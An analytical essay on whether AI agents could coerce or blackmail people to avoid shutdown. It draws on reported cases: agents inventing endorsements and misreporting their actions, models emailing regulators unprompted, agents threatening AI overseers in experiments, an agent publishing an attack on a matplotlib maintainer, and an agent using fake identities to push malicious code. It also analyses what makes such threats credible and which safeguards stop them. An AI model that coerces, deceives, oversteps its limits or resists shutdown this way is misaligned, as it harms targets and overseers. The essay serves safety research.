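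Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and two people there separately turned down Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The agents exaggerated this claim further with each e-mail, until Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 understood that it had been turned down and kept a note of this, but still told people that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

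A coercer that reads replies this badly would have trouble making its threat conditional, because it has to know whether the target has complied. It will never carry out the threat if it mistakes a polite refusal for consent, and it will punish a target that gave in if it mistakes compliance for refusal. A target worried about assurance fears the second mistake.

Among the other models in the project, GPT-5 sent seven e-mails, also with invented endorsements, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven accurate ones. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reported sending e-mails to promote its online shop, and a follower of the project had to tell it that it had not sent them.

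Around Christmas 2025, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited e-mails to famous programmers, with the goal of performing random acts of kindness. According to the project's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum complained, and the agents switched to building an opt-in system. Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, answered his thank-you note with a furious public post, which appears in Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited Act of Kindness*. The programmer Simon Willison, who traced Pike's note to AI Village, reproduces a step in which GPT-5.2 tried to confirm a recipient's full address by opening the header of a thank-you note it had sent.

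Famous programmers are easier to contact than most people because many run public projects and expect mail from strangers. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* describes a similar case, in which an agent that wrote about its possible consciousness contacted researchers who study the subject. In both cases the agents could choose from a large group and lost nothing if some messages failed. The same was true when AI Village agents organised an event in San Francisco, which drew 23 people, according to *My pitch for the AI Village*. But an agent trying to stop its replacement may need to reach one particular engineer who has no public profile.

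### Reports to regulators and the press

Models have also chosen outside recipients in simulated tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes one example. Claude Opus 4 was working in a fictional drug company, with instructions to act boldly in service of its values, when it found plans to falsify trial data. It emailed the US drug regulator and the health department's inspector general, copying in the securities regulator and the news organisation ProPublica, before the simulated user could intervene. The addresses appear in the model's command to the mail tool, and Anthropic does not say that the scenario supplied them.

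The developer Theo Browne then built a benchmark, SnitchBench, to try the same thing on other models. Willison (2025), in *How often do LLMs snitch?*, reports that when given an email tool and told to act boldly, models contacted the government in 77.8 per cent of runs and the press in 18.9 per cent. Claude Opus 4 contacted the government every time, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in just over a quarter of runs.

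Willison also recreated the test with his own code. Neither his prompt nor his mail tool named a recipient, so the models had to decide whom to contact. Claude Opus 4 wrote to the drug regulator and to a legal office in the health department. DeepSeek-R1 wrote to the regulator, ProPublica, the Wall Street Journal and the company's compliance officer. o4-mini wrote only to the company's heads of compliance and legal affairs.

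These were sensible choices, but nobody knows whether the messages would have arrived. Willison's mail tool only displayed each message and told the model it had been sent, so the model got the same confirmation for an invented address as for a real one. Some of the addresses look like guesses. Across Anthropic's example and Willison's runs, the models used four addresses for the drug regulator, on two domains. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also gave the same fictional company two different domains.

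A blackmailer has to be able to tell the target who will receive the evidence, and the tests suggest that models can name suitable regulators and newspapers without looking them up, although none of these reports was a coercive threat. Regulators and newspapers accept tips from strangers, and many publish an address for them. The tests did not cover the separate task of finding an address for the person being threatened.

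Anthropic said that the whistleblowing had appeared only in tests that combined broad access to tools with special instructions to take initiative. Later tests found it in more models, and Anthropic (2025) elicited it again when using AI agents to audit 14 models. *Investigating Alignment Conflicts in Tool-Calling Enabled LLMs* gave open-source models confidential documents to process in 128 scenarios from 16 fields. The models overrode their instructions up to 47.7 per cent of the time, by reporting what they had read, leaking data or tampering with evidence.

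### How often people respond to an agent's e-mail

Most of the evidence on whether people respond comes from studies of phishing, in which a message tries to trick its recipient into clicking a link. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of spear phishing, in which the message is tailored to one person, on 101 people, most of them recruited through universities. Of those who received an ordinary scam e-mail, 12 per cent clicked. The rate was 54 per cent both for an e-mail by human experts and for e-mails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, and 56 per cent for e-mails from the same system with some human corrections.

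With about 25 people in each group, a result of 54 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 35 to 70 per cent. The experts wrote a single e-mail for their whole group, so the tie doesn't mean the system matched a person writing to each recipient individually. The participants had signed up expecting targeted marketing e-mails, which may have made them more likely to click.

The system's research was accurate and sufficient for 88 per cent of the people it investigated. It found the right person but little useful information in another 8 per cent of cases, and profiled the wrong person in 4 per cent. Participants had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which made even people with common names easy to identify. An agent that starts with less information would presumably make more mistakes. Such mistakes are more serious in blackmail than in phishing, where writing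 to the wrong person costs only a few cents, because the blackmailer may reveal the secret to a stranger. A 2026 journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, repeats the 2024 figures and adds no new participants.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger field experiment, with 7,741 staff at a German university.

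| Type of e-mail | Sent | Delivered | Clicked, as a share of those delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 10.4 per cent |
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24.2 per cent |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 3.7 per cent |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 4.1 per cent |

The paper gives the first click rate as 10.0 per cent of messages sent. On either basis, the AI-personalised e-mails had more than twice the click rate of the generic ones and less than half that of the researcher's. The researcher spent seven minutes on each person, while the automated process cost about three cents an e-mail.

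The click rates were probably lower than in the earlier study because the university had warned staff to expect a phishing exercise and had run similar ones before. Czybik and colleagues also used fairly small models on their own machines. In an informal trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles than those models, so an attacker with a current commercial model might do better.

The e-mails were least effective on the people about whom the models had the most information. About 6 per cent of people with the longest profiles clicked, compared with about 12 per cent of those with short or medium-length profiles. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drop the specific details that made a message convincing. People with a large public presence may also be warier of strangers' e-mails. If the same happens with threats, an agent that has more facts about its target may write a vaguer message.

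In the university study, 89.5 per cent of the e-mails arrived, compared with perhaps one in eight at AI Village. The researchers had collected the addresses themselves, mostly from the university's public pages, so the difference shows how much a reliable list helps. An agent inside a company usually has such a list in its address book.

Click rates may understate how many targets would read a threat. Someone who reads a phishing e-mail and sees through it doesn't click, but someone who reads a threat has received it, whether or not they trust the sender. At least as many people must have read the e-mails as clicked, and possibly many more did. Some newer studies don't measure clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead asked people to rate how suspicious AI-written e-mails looked, because sending them to real targets would have raised serious ethical concerns.

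### What stops an agent's messages

An agent outside the target's organisation needs an account to send from, and many services try to keep automated users out. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published two e-mails whose senders described themselves as AI agents. The first sender wrote that its operator had given it a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. The obstacles it listed included captchas (puzzles meant to tell people from software) on several social networks, sites that treated its internet address as suspicious, a forum that deleted a post because the account was less than a week old, and payment services that took days to release money. It said it had never got far enough to face an identity check.

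Sending e-mail was easier. The first agent reported that the receiving servers accepted six of its seven messages. The second had to use another provider because most mail services rejected messages from its own server. Both accounts come from the senders. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier thought both e-mails sounded like AI, but when a reader suggested that a person might be posing as an agent, he replied that this was possible. An accepted message can also end up in a spam folder. Schneier could only publish messages that had reached him, so his post doesn't show how many other agents failed.

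The first agent also had orders not to forge documents, use its operator's identity or deny being an AI if someone sincerely asked. A dishonest agent might get past more of these barriers. One agent created fake identities to try to trick real people into installing malicious code, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*. An agent that attacks its target in public, as one did to the matplotlib maintainer, doesn't need an address, but it gives up the secrecy that blackmail depends on.

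Spam filters are better at stopping mass mailings than individual messages. Heiding and colleagues found that many e-mail programs blocked the real scam messages they first tried, often because people had already reported the text or links as spam. A newly written message has no such history. In the university study, the researchers put their server on the filter's list of trusted senders so the e-mails would arrive. When they ran 3,949 messages through the filter, it flagged one. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names, but a threat to one person might use a name only once.

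Language models may be better filters. In tests by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25 per cent of 363 phishing e-mails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But with so few legitimate e-mails tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 15 per cent, which would make the filter unusable in an ordinary mailbox. A blackmail message may also contain no link or false pretext, though a filter could detect an explicit demand.

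Inside a company, most of these barriers disappear, as they did for Alex in Summit Bridge. The remaining safeguard is to have a person approve each message before it is sent. A reviewer who read Alex's message to Kyle would have had good reason to stop it. The veiled threat that Gemini drafted about Raj would be harder to catch, especially if the reviewer didn't know about the relationship it alluded to.

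Approval also takes time. Heiding and colleagues needed about a minute to check each AI-written e-mail, even when they changed nothing. At that rate, reviewing AI Village's 300 e-mails would have taken five hours. A busy employee might start approving messages without reading them. A company could save time by requiring approval only for messages to outsiders. That rule would have covered Claude Opus 4's reports to the regulators, but Alex could still have threatened Kyle without approval, because they worked for the same company.

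## Can an agent convince its target that the threat will be carried out?

An agent that can read someone's mail can easily prove that it knows a secret. It is much harder to show that it will reveal the secret if the target refuses, or keep quiet if the target complies. By the formula derived earlier, a target should comply when c < (r − s)h, where c is the target's loss from complying, h is the harm, and r and s are the chances of harm that the target expects after refusing and after complying. Researchers have tested threats between models, and criminals have found that some people will pay a stranger who has no secret to reveal. But nobody seems to have measured how people respond when they know a threat comes from an AI.

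### What makes punishment believable

An agent can punish a refusal only if it is still running, can still reach the people who must not find out, and decides to act. Suppose Kyle, the executive in Summit Bridge, thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Alex would e-mail his wife if it could, but an 80 per cent chance that he can cut off its e-mail first. Then r, the probability he assigns to being punished if he refuses, is 0.18 (0.9 × 0.2). If he believed that the e-mails would go out even after he shut Alex down, r would be 0.9. A company can therefore make an agent's threats much less credible by ensuring that nothing the agent has started continues after a shutdown.

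Alex could prove what it had read by quoting the e-mail about the tie, but doing so would also show Kyle which account to lock. The quote wouldn't prove that Alex could reach Kyle's wife. The agents in AI Village invented most of the addresses they wrote to, and a target who sees that an agent has the wrong address for his wife has good reason to doubt the rest of the threat.

Timing is a particular problem for an agent trying to avoid a shutdown. If it waits for Kyle's answer, he can answer by revoking its access. If it sends the evidence before he can do that, it punishes him without knowing what he has decided, so r and s are both 1 and he has no reason to comply. The fixed deadline in Summit Bridge helped Alex because Alex could have waited until just before five o'clock for Kyle to cancel the wipe, although Kyle could have brought the wipe forward.

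Even an agent that can still act has little to gain by punishing someone who has already refused. A human blackmailer might do it out of anger, or to frighten the next victim. Kyle has no good way to judge whether a model would do the same, especially since one model can act differently in repeated runs of the same scenario. Anthropic's blackmail rates don't help him, because they don't measure how often a model carries out its threat. A target who knows that newer Claude models almost always refuse to blackmail might assume that a person is using the agent's account.

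### What the target can do instead

Kyle could also tell his wife himself. Suppose h is 100, r is 0.9, s is 0.4 and he would lose 30 by meeting the demand. He expects to lose 90 by refusing and 70 (30 plus 40) by complying, so with only those two choices he would comply. But if he would lose only 60 by confessing, because his wife would take it better from him than from a machine, he should confess. The agent would then have to demand less than 20 to make complying the better choice. Confessing also rules out further demands over the same secret.

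Reporting the agent is often the quickest way to stop it. Most companies would treat a threat from their own software as a security incident, and an administrator could disable the account in minutes. However, the investigators will probably read the threat and the e-mails it is based on, so an employee who reports the agent may expose the secret to colleagues. Reporting also achieves little if the operator told the agent to make the threat.

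Finally, the target can say that the evidence is fake. That claim is easier to believe now that anyone can generate a convincing e-mail or photograph, and an agent that can write files could have forged the evidence itself. An employer could check the mail server's records, but a wife usually couldn't, so a denial may work better at home than at work, though some people will believe the accusation anyway.

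### Why an agent's promise to keep quiet is weak

Suppose Kyle fully trusts Alex to keep its side of the bargain. The company may still have a log of everything Alex wrote, including the threat. If three administrators can read the log, and Kyle thinks each has an independent 10 per cent chance of talking, there is a 27 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³) that the secret will come out even if he complies. If he also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Alex would punish a refusal, the chance of exposure is about 0.85 if he refuses (r) and 0.27 if he complies (s). The risk of a leak lowers the most he should pay from 80 to 58.

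It is also unclear who is making the promise. The company may run several copies of the same model, and a copy that starts tomorrow with no record of the bargain could find the same e-mails and threaten Kyle again. A later version of the model would have made no promise. Alex could delete the e-mails in front of Kyle, but it couldn't prove that no other copy existed.

Deleting them would also defeat Alex's purpose, because Kyle can't make a binding promise either. He could cancel the wipe today and reschedule it tomorrow, so Alex needs to keep its leverage for as long as it wants to keep running. Someone who pays a blackmailer once can hope to be left alone afterward, but Kyle would have to keep working with Alex.

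Posner notes that human blackmailers risk prison if they publish. That risk gives victims some protection even after they refuse. An agent can't go to prison, and although its operator can shut it down or retrain it, an agent that already expects to be wiped has nothing more to lose. This makes its threat to publish if Kyle refuses more believable, but it weakens its promise not to publish if he complies just as much, since nothing would deter it from publishing anyway.

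*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research programme on preventing conflict between very capable AI systems, with credibility as a main subject. Researchers in this field think such systems might be able to make binding commitments in ways people cannot. For example, an AI might hand a task to a second system whose instructions the other side can inspect. Two AIs could then each commit to cooperate only if the other had made the same commitment.

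Kyle can't use any of this, because he has only an e-mail to go on. Even if he could see Alex's instructions, he couldn't reliably predict the model's behavior from them. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that commitment problems and information failures are especially likely in conflicts between AI and people, partly because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. The paper is about war with AI of broadly human ability, but a single blackmail victim faces the same obstacles.

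Theories of war suggest another reason to refuse. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to honour a settlement once it has the upper hand, so its rival may prefer to fight before then. Similarly, every day that Kyle lets Alex run, it reads more of the company's mail and may find more to use against him. He may decide that refusing now would do him less harm than refusing later.

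### When one model threatens another

Smith and colleagues, in their experiments with AI overseers, gave the attacking agent punishments that visibly worked. In the research review, for instance, the agent could file reports accusing the reviewer of delay, and enough reports would trigger a formal review of the reviewer's role. It could also flag the report's lead author to the consortium behind the study. The lead author was a fictional early-career scientist whose tenure depended on the publication. The prompt did not point out that these tools gave the agent leverage, so the agent had to work this out by looking up the state of the project.

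The reviewer saw an alert for each report, so the agent could file one and threaten to file a second. Schelling similarly advised splitting a large threat into small ones. Across the coercion runs, agents used their tools to penalise the target 65 per cent of the time and made a conditional threat 54 per cent of the time.

Six models played the attacker and three played the overseer. The researchers compared coercion with persuasion and deception by how much each raised the overseer's approval rate, in percentage points:

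| Instruction to the attacker | Runs where it made the attempt and kept to its instructions | All runs with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 35.53 | 31.20 |
| Persuade | 17.68 | 18.94 |
| Coerce | 14.96 | 5.72 |

The two figures for coercion differ largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95 per cent of its runs. The effect of a threat can also be estimated from all the runs, by dividing the instruction's effect by the share of runs in which it produced a threat (about 62 per cent). This gives 9.5 points. But approvals also rose in runs without a threat, probably in part because the overseer had several chances to approve. Allowing for this reduces the estimate to about 6 points.

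Coercion had no detectable effect in the data-protection review. In the code review and the research review, it raised approvals by about 30 points in runs where the attacker attempted it, and by 13.86 and 8.56 points respectively across all runs. This is surprising because Smith and colleagues expected coercion to work only on an overseer with room for judgement, yet the data-protection overseer had the most lenient instructions and the code reviewer's policy required it to ignore business pressure.

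Smith and colleagues can't attribute even these approvals to the threats, because the agents rarely relied on threats alone. Of 943 approvals that followed a threat, 99.7 per cent came either in the overseer's first reply or after the agent had also argued its case. Agents also made false claims in 42 per cent of the coercion runs. Models that threatened more often did not get more approvals. Kimi K2.6 threatened the overseer in 98 per cent of its runs and Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did, yet both got approval in about 18 per cent of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 threatened in every run but got approval in only 13 and 12 per cent, respectively.

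The overseers never gave the threats as a reason to approve, even in the 71 sentences of their approval messages that mentioned the threats or the harm from carrying them out. The arguments may have persuaded the overseers, or may have let them give in to the threats without admitting it, as people and states sometimes do. The overseers' step-by-step reasoning was switched off, so there is no record of how they reached their decisions.

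When overseers refused after a threat, they named the coercion in 80 per cent of cases and said in 77 per cent that it had no bearing on their assessment. They had evidently understood the threats, and the alerts showed that the agent could carry them out. Perhaps h was close to zero, because a model probably doesn't have much to lose from a bad performance report. If so, the experiment may understate how well the same tactics would work on a person with a job and a mortgage. But people also resent threats and can turn to a manager or the police, so it might instead overstate how well they would work.

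In a further test, two assistants each had to find a meeting time for a different employee. When instructed to coerce, the first assistant could not give up its preferred time or argue for it on the merits. It got that time in 53.5 per cent of coercion runs, compared with 2.7 per cent when it negotiated normally, but 44.7 per cent of coercion runs ended with no meeting. The average outcome was therefore only slightly better than under normal negotiation, which usually produced a compromise. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 scored zero in every coercion run against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

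These results show the harm an inflexible commitment can do when the other side won't yield. They are weaker evidence about threats because, relative to normal negotiation, assistants that never made a threat did at least as well as those that did. Refusing to budge may have been enough. The researchers also acknowledge that few real agents would have as much authority over an overseer as the attackers had.

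### Bluffs and follow-through in simulations

Wargames are a better test of whether models do what they announce. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both leaders publicly announced what they intended to do and privately chose what they would actually do. The models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

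The models' threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. When both sides were highly credible, conflicts escalated faster. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. So a target can believe a threat and still not comply, if it regards giving in as worse than the punishment or expects to be punished anyway. The study's design may have encouraged this refusal to give in, since the models were playing national leaders in a contest that one side would win.

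The game also made promises hard to trust. Random accidents sometimes turned a leader's chosen action into a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was accidental, so it could look like a broken promise to the opponent. The models also kept a lasting memory of any time an opponent had gone far beyond its stated intentions, while their memory of ordinary moves faded.

Past behaviour was a poor guide too. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75 per cent of those with one. Payne describes it as seemingly passive in open-ended games but willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. An opponent who had seen only the open-ended games would have set r much too low.

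Escalation without restraint also weakens assurance, because the target has little reason to think that concessions would keep it safe. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier wargames in which five models played eight countries through a 14-day crisis. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated during a simulation.

An agent can announce consequences that it has no power to bring about. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), models ran a simulated vending-machine business over many hundreds of messages. A Claude Sonnet model concluded that the business had closed and that someone was stealing its money. It wrote an urgent report to the FBI's internet crime centre, then declared that the business was dead and that the FBI owned its assets. The model made no demand, so this was not a coercive threat, but if an agent later made a demand in the same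 tone, its target would probably think it was malfunctioning.

As Ellsberg thought, a threat can be more believable when whoever makes it seems irrational. But a target who believes an agent is malfunctioning would have just as much reason to fear it after complying as before.

### People who paid for a bluff

Criminals have made money from threats they could not carry out. In mass sextortion, a spammer e-mails huge numbers of people, claiming to have compromising pictures or videos of them and threatening to send these to their contacts unless they pay in Bitcoin. He usually has no such material. In *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies*, Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Romiti (2019) collected 4,340,736 of these e-mails and traced payments to the Bitcoin addresses in them. Only 245 of the 12,533 addresses had received any money. Using these and related addresses, they counted 2,252 to 2,346 payments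 over 11 months, worth $1.30 million to $1.35 million in total, or about $577 each.

Nobody knows what share of recipients paid. A spam filter had blocked all 4.3 million e-mails in the collection, so the payments came from people who received other messages with the same payment addresses. To estimate costs roughly, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues assumed that the spammers rented a network of infected computers that could send 100 million e-mails a month for $10,000. If the spammers had used all that capacity, about one e-mail in 480,000 would have led to a payment. They would have broken even with one payment per 5.8 million e-mails.

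Other counts are similar, although some of the campaigns probably overlap. Fortune (2019) reports that the security firm Area 1 found $949,000 in payments, averaging $593.56. Sophos, also a security firm, traced about $473,000 over five months. It says half a percent of each "message volley" led to payment, but this seems to count Bitcoin addresses or batches of e-mail, not people. Digital Shadows found $332,000 from more than 3,100 sending addresses and about $540 per victim, according to The Next Web's *Blackmailers made $332,000 in Bitcoin during 'sextortion' scam* (2019). Those figures imply only about 615 victims, so many people must have paid from several addresses. SANS Internet Storm Center has since analysed 1,888 such e-mails sent between June 2021 and August 2025.

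The formula helps explain why a recipient may pay even if he thinks the threat is almost certainly a bluff. Suppose he would give $20,000 to keep such a video from everyone he knows. If the demand is $577, he should pay when r − s is more than about 3 per cent.

Many of the e-mails include a password that the recipient has used, as false proof that the sender has broken into the recipient's computer. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues found about half of a large sample of these passwords in publicly available data from old breaches. The spammers did not ask for more money when they included a password. They also reused Bitcoin addresses across different messages, so nobody can tell whether the passwords made people more likely to pay.

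A bluff that works on one person in several hundred thousand is enough for a spammer but almost useless to an agent that needs a particular engineer to cancel a shutdown. An agent that knew a real secret would presumably do much better, but these payments don't show how much better. They also came from people who thought they were dealing with a human criminal.

### Would people believe an AI?

The closest evidence comes from survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) on nuclear threats. Payne cites them as showing that a threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because people have less control over whether it is carried out. This agrees with Schelling's advice to leave as little as possible to discretion. But in that case a state makes the threat and the machine only helps to enforce it. The target knows who is responsible and can negotiate with them. When an agent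 acts for itself, the target has no such party to negotiate with, and people might find the agent's threat either more frightening or easier to ignore.

Researchers can't blackmail volunteers with real secrets, but they could run a safer test by giving each volunteer some money and having an opponent threaten to destroy most of it unless the volunteer hands over a small part. They would tell half the volunteers that the opponent was a person and half that it was an AI, and some could pay to switch the AI off. To measure r and s directly, the researchers would ask each volunteer, before the decision, to estimate the chance of losing the money after refusing (r) and after complying (s).

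## Have agents done any of this to real people?

AI agents have published an attack on one software developer and used fake identities to pressure another, but there is no record of a conditional threat in either case. A human criminal has made such threats against organisations, using Claude to break into their systems, sort the stolen data and write the demands. An investor has also described an agent that threatened to send an employee's e-mails to the board, but no one has publicly confirmed his story.

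### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

On 10 February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to speed up matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The agent ran on OpenClaw, then very new software that lets a language model operate accounts and programs for days with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the submission. His blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that the project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from.

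The agent looked through Shambaugh's past work and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias and gatekeeping. It left a link to the post under the closed request. A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), called this a "counterattack" and claimed that the whole dispute had taken two hours. It listed "Research is weaponizable" as one of the lessons. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh "doubles down", consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents.

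The agent mainly accused Shambaugh of hypocrisy. It had found that matplotlib had accepted at least seven performance improvements from him, including one that made some code 25 per cent faster, but it complained that he had closed its own pull request for a 36 per cent improvement.

But the agent had not discovered or measured that improvement. In the copy of the request that Longterm Wiki keeps as *PR #31132*, the agent takes the figure from the task description. Shambaugh says he found the improvement, described the solution and ran the benchmarks himself. The figure was also the higher of the two results in the request. In the other case, the code ran 24 per cent faster, slightly less than the 25 per cent that the agent held against him.

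The agent also claimed that Shambaugh had acted out of ego and insecurity, and because he felt threatened by AI. The only evidence for this in its summary is the closed request and his own similar work. Shambaugh reports that the agent's posts also contained obvious factual hallucinations, and according to the entry in the AI Incident Database's *OpenClaw* list, he disputed some of the claims.

None of this gave the agent much leverage. Shambaugh had done the work in public under his own name, so there was no secret to reveal, and the post could hurt him only if readers accepted the agent's interpretation. The agent could easily reach him by commenting on the page where he had just turned it down, but its first comment contained the wrong link, so it had to delete the comment and post another.

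Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to shame him into accepting the code. But it did not warn him before publishing, and its summary mentions no offer to remove the post if he changed his mind. By the time he read the post, the harm had already happened and did not depend on what he did next. In the earlier notation, r and s were equal, so giving in would have gained him nothing unless he feared further attacks.

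An offer to remove the post would not have been worth much either. The agent boasted that it had created a permanent public record, and other people soon copied and discussed the post. Later that week, the agent published an apology but left the original attack online. Someone in Shambaugh's position would have had little reason to expect that complying would end the harm.

Attacks like this could still influence other maintainers. Suppose a volunteer thinks that one refusal in 20 will provoke an attack, and that dealing with an attack would take 20 hours. The volunteer would then expect to lose an average of an hour per refusal, so accepting a small, harmless change may seem less trouble. If agents published enough attacks, they could have a coercive effect on people they had never threatened.

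### Did the agent decide to attack him?

The agent's operator contacted Shambaugh anonymously about six days after the attack. Shambaugh reports that the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine, told it to check regularly for replies to its work, and asked it to blog often. Most of the operator's messages to the agent were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking.

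The operator denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh or reading the post before it appeared. The operator says that after the agent passed on the angry reactions, they told it only to act more professionally. As written, one sentence in the statement says that the operator did tell the agent what to say, but the denials before and after it suggest that a "not" is missing.

The operator also shared the agent's "soul" document, a plain-English file that sets its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right and not to let people or other AIs bully it. Other instructions were to support free speech, behave decently and not leak private information. Nothing in the file mentioned retaliation. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech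 had appeared.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its operator's direction or approval. He gives a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent or prompted a chatbot to write it in an ordinary chat.

Shambaugh's best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code. He found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. It had also done the research and written two posts of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. The writing looked machine-made, unlike the operator's later statement, which had spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. The agent also apologised and attacked nobody else,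 which would be odd if someone were using it to provoke people.

This is strong evidence that software did the research and the writing. It is much weaker evidence of who had the idea, because the operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any point during the 59 hours. The only public logs are of the agent's actions on GitHub, and the anonymous operator could have invented both the statement and the soul document. The operator might have wanted attention, and had a reason to play down their part after the post caused outrage.

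Some observers were sceptical from the start. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and points out that much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network supposedly for agents, came from people. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of that activity. Willison (2026) was less sceptical, and considered the agent autonomous enough to have answered the closed request with a blog post.

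The dispute matters more for propensity than for capability. The agent was able to research a stranger and publish a persuasive attack on him, whoever had the idea. But if the operator ordered the attack, the case doesn't show how often an agent would choose to do this. Even if Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, the soul document had primed the agent for a confrontation, much as permissive system prompts raised some models' blackmail rates in the reruns of Summit Bridge.

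In this incident, the operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing. Switching like this can keep a developer from noticing such an attack. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if someone asked for it on their websites. But an agent could get around such a refusal by splitting the work into steps that each look harmless, as the profiling agents did.

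### What the attack achieved

The attack did not change the decision. The maintainers later concluded that the improvement was too fragile, varied too much between machines and was not worth making, so they would have turned the code down anyway. If the agent wanted its change in matplotlib, it was pressing someone to accept code that had no technical case for it.

The effect on readers was larger. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw across the internet sided with the agent, usually where somebody had linked directly to its blog. People who read his account or the full GitHub discussion were less sympathetic to the agent. On GitHub, the agent's comment drew 7 approving and 245 disapproving reactions, according to Longterm Wiki, a heavily automated reference site. These counts suggest that the attack worked better on people who had read only the agent's side, though neither count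 is a survey and Shambaugh was not a neutral observer.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, then made things worse by publishing an article about the incident with quotations that Shambaugh had never written. It later withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated the quotations. A threatener can't promise to undo this kind of damage, because it can't control what other people and programs add to the story.

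Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He knew the author was software, so he did not have to fear that an obsessive stranger might come after him. He had removed his personal information from data brokers' records and was careful about what he posted under his own name, which left the agent less to find. He also had time to write a detailed reply the same day, which he thinks has protected his reputation so far. Someone with less time or technical knowledge might have been much more frightened.

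However, Shambaugh could not switch off the agent, Rathbun. Kyle, the executive in Summit Bridge, could have ended Alex's access to the company's mail, but Shambaugh had to ask an unknown operator to stop Rathbun, which stayed active for six days after the attack. If it had threatened to publish something else, Shambaugh would have had little reason to think he could prevent it, so his estimate of r would have been higher than Kyle's.

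### Fake identities in a government test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a different kind of pressure while testing whether agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. It had given the agents internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

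| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went beyond the test in about one run in five. That figure probably overstates how often it came up with the idea independently. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by a single agent.

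That agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

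The agent also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. One recipient, a member of the public, suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of these attempts, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

AISI describes pressure on the maintainer but reports no threat to harm them, and its public account doesn't mention the agent finding or using anything damaging about anyone. In Smith and colleagues' terms, this was mainly deception. A crowd of apparent supporters can make it awkward to say no, but the maintainer would have lost very little by refusing, so h was close to zero. The failure is therefore poor evidence about how the maintainer would have responded to a threat backed by real leverage.

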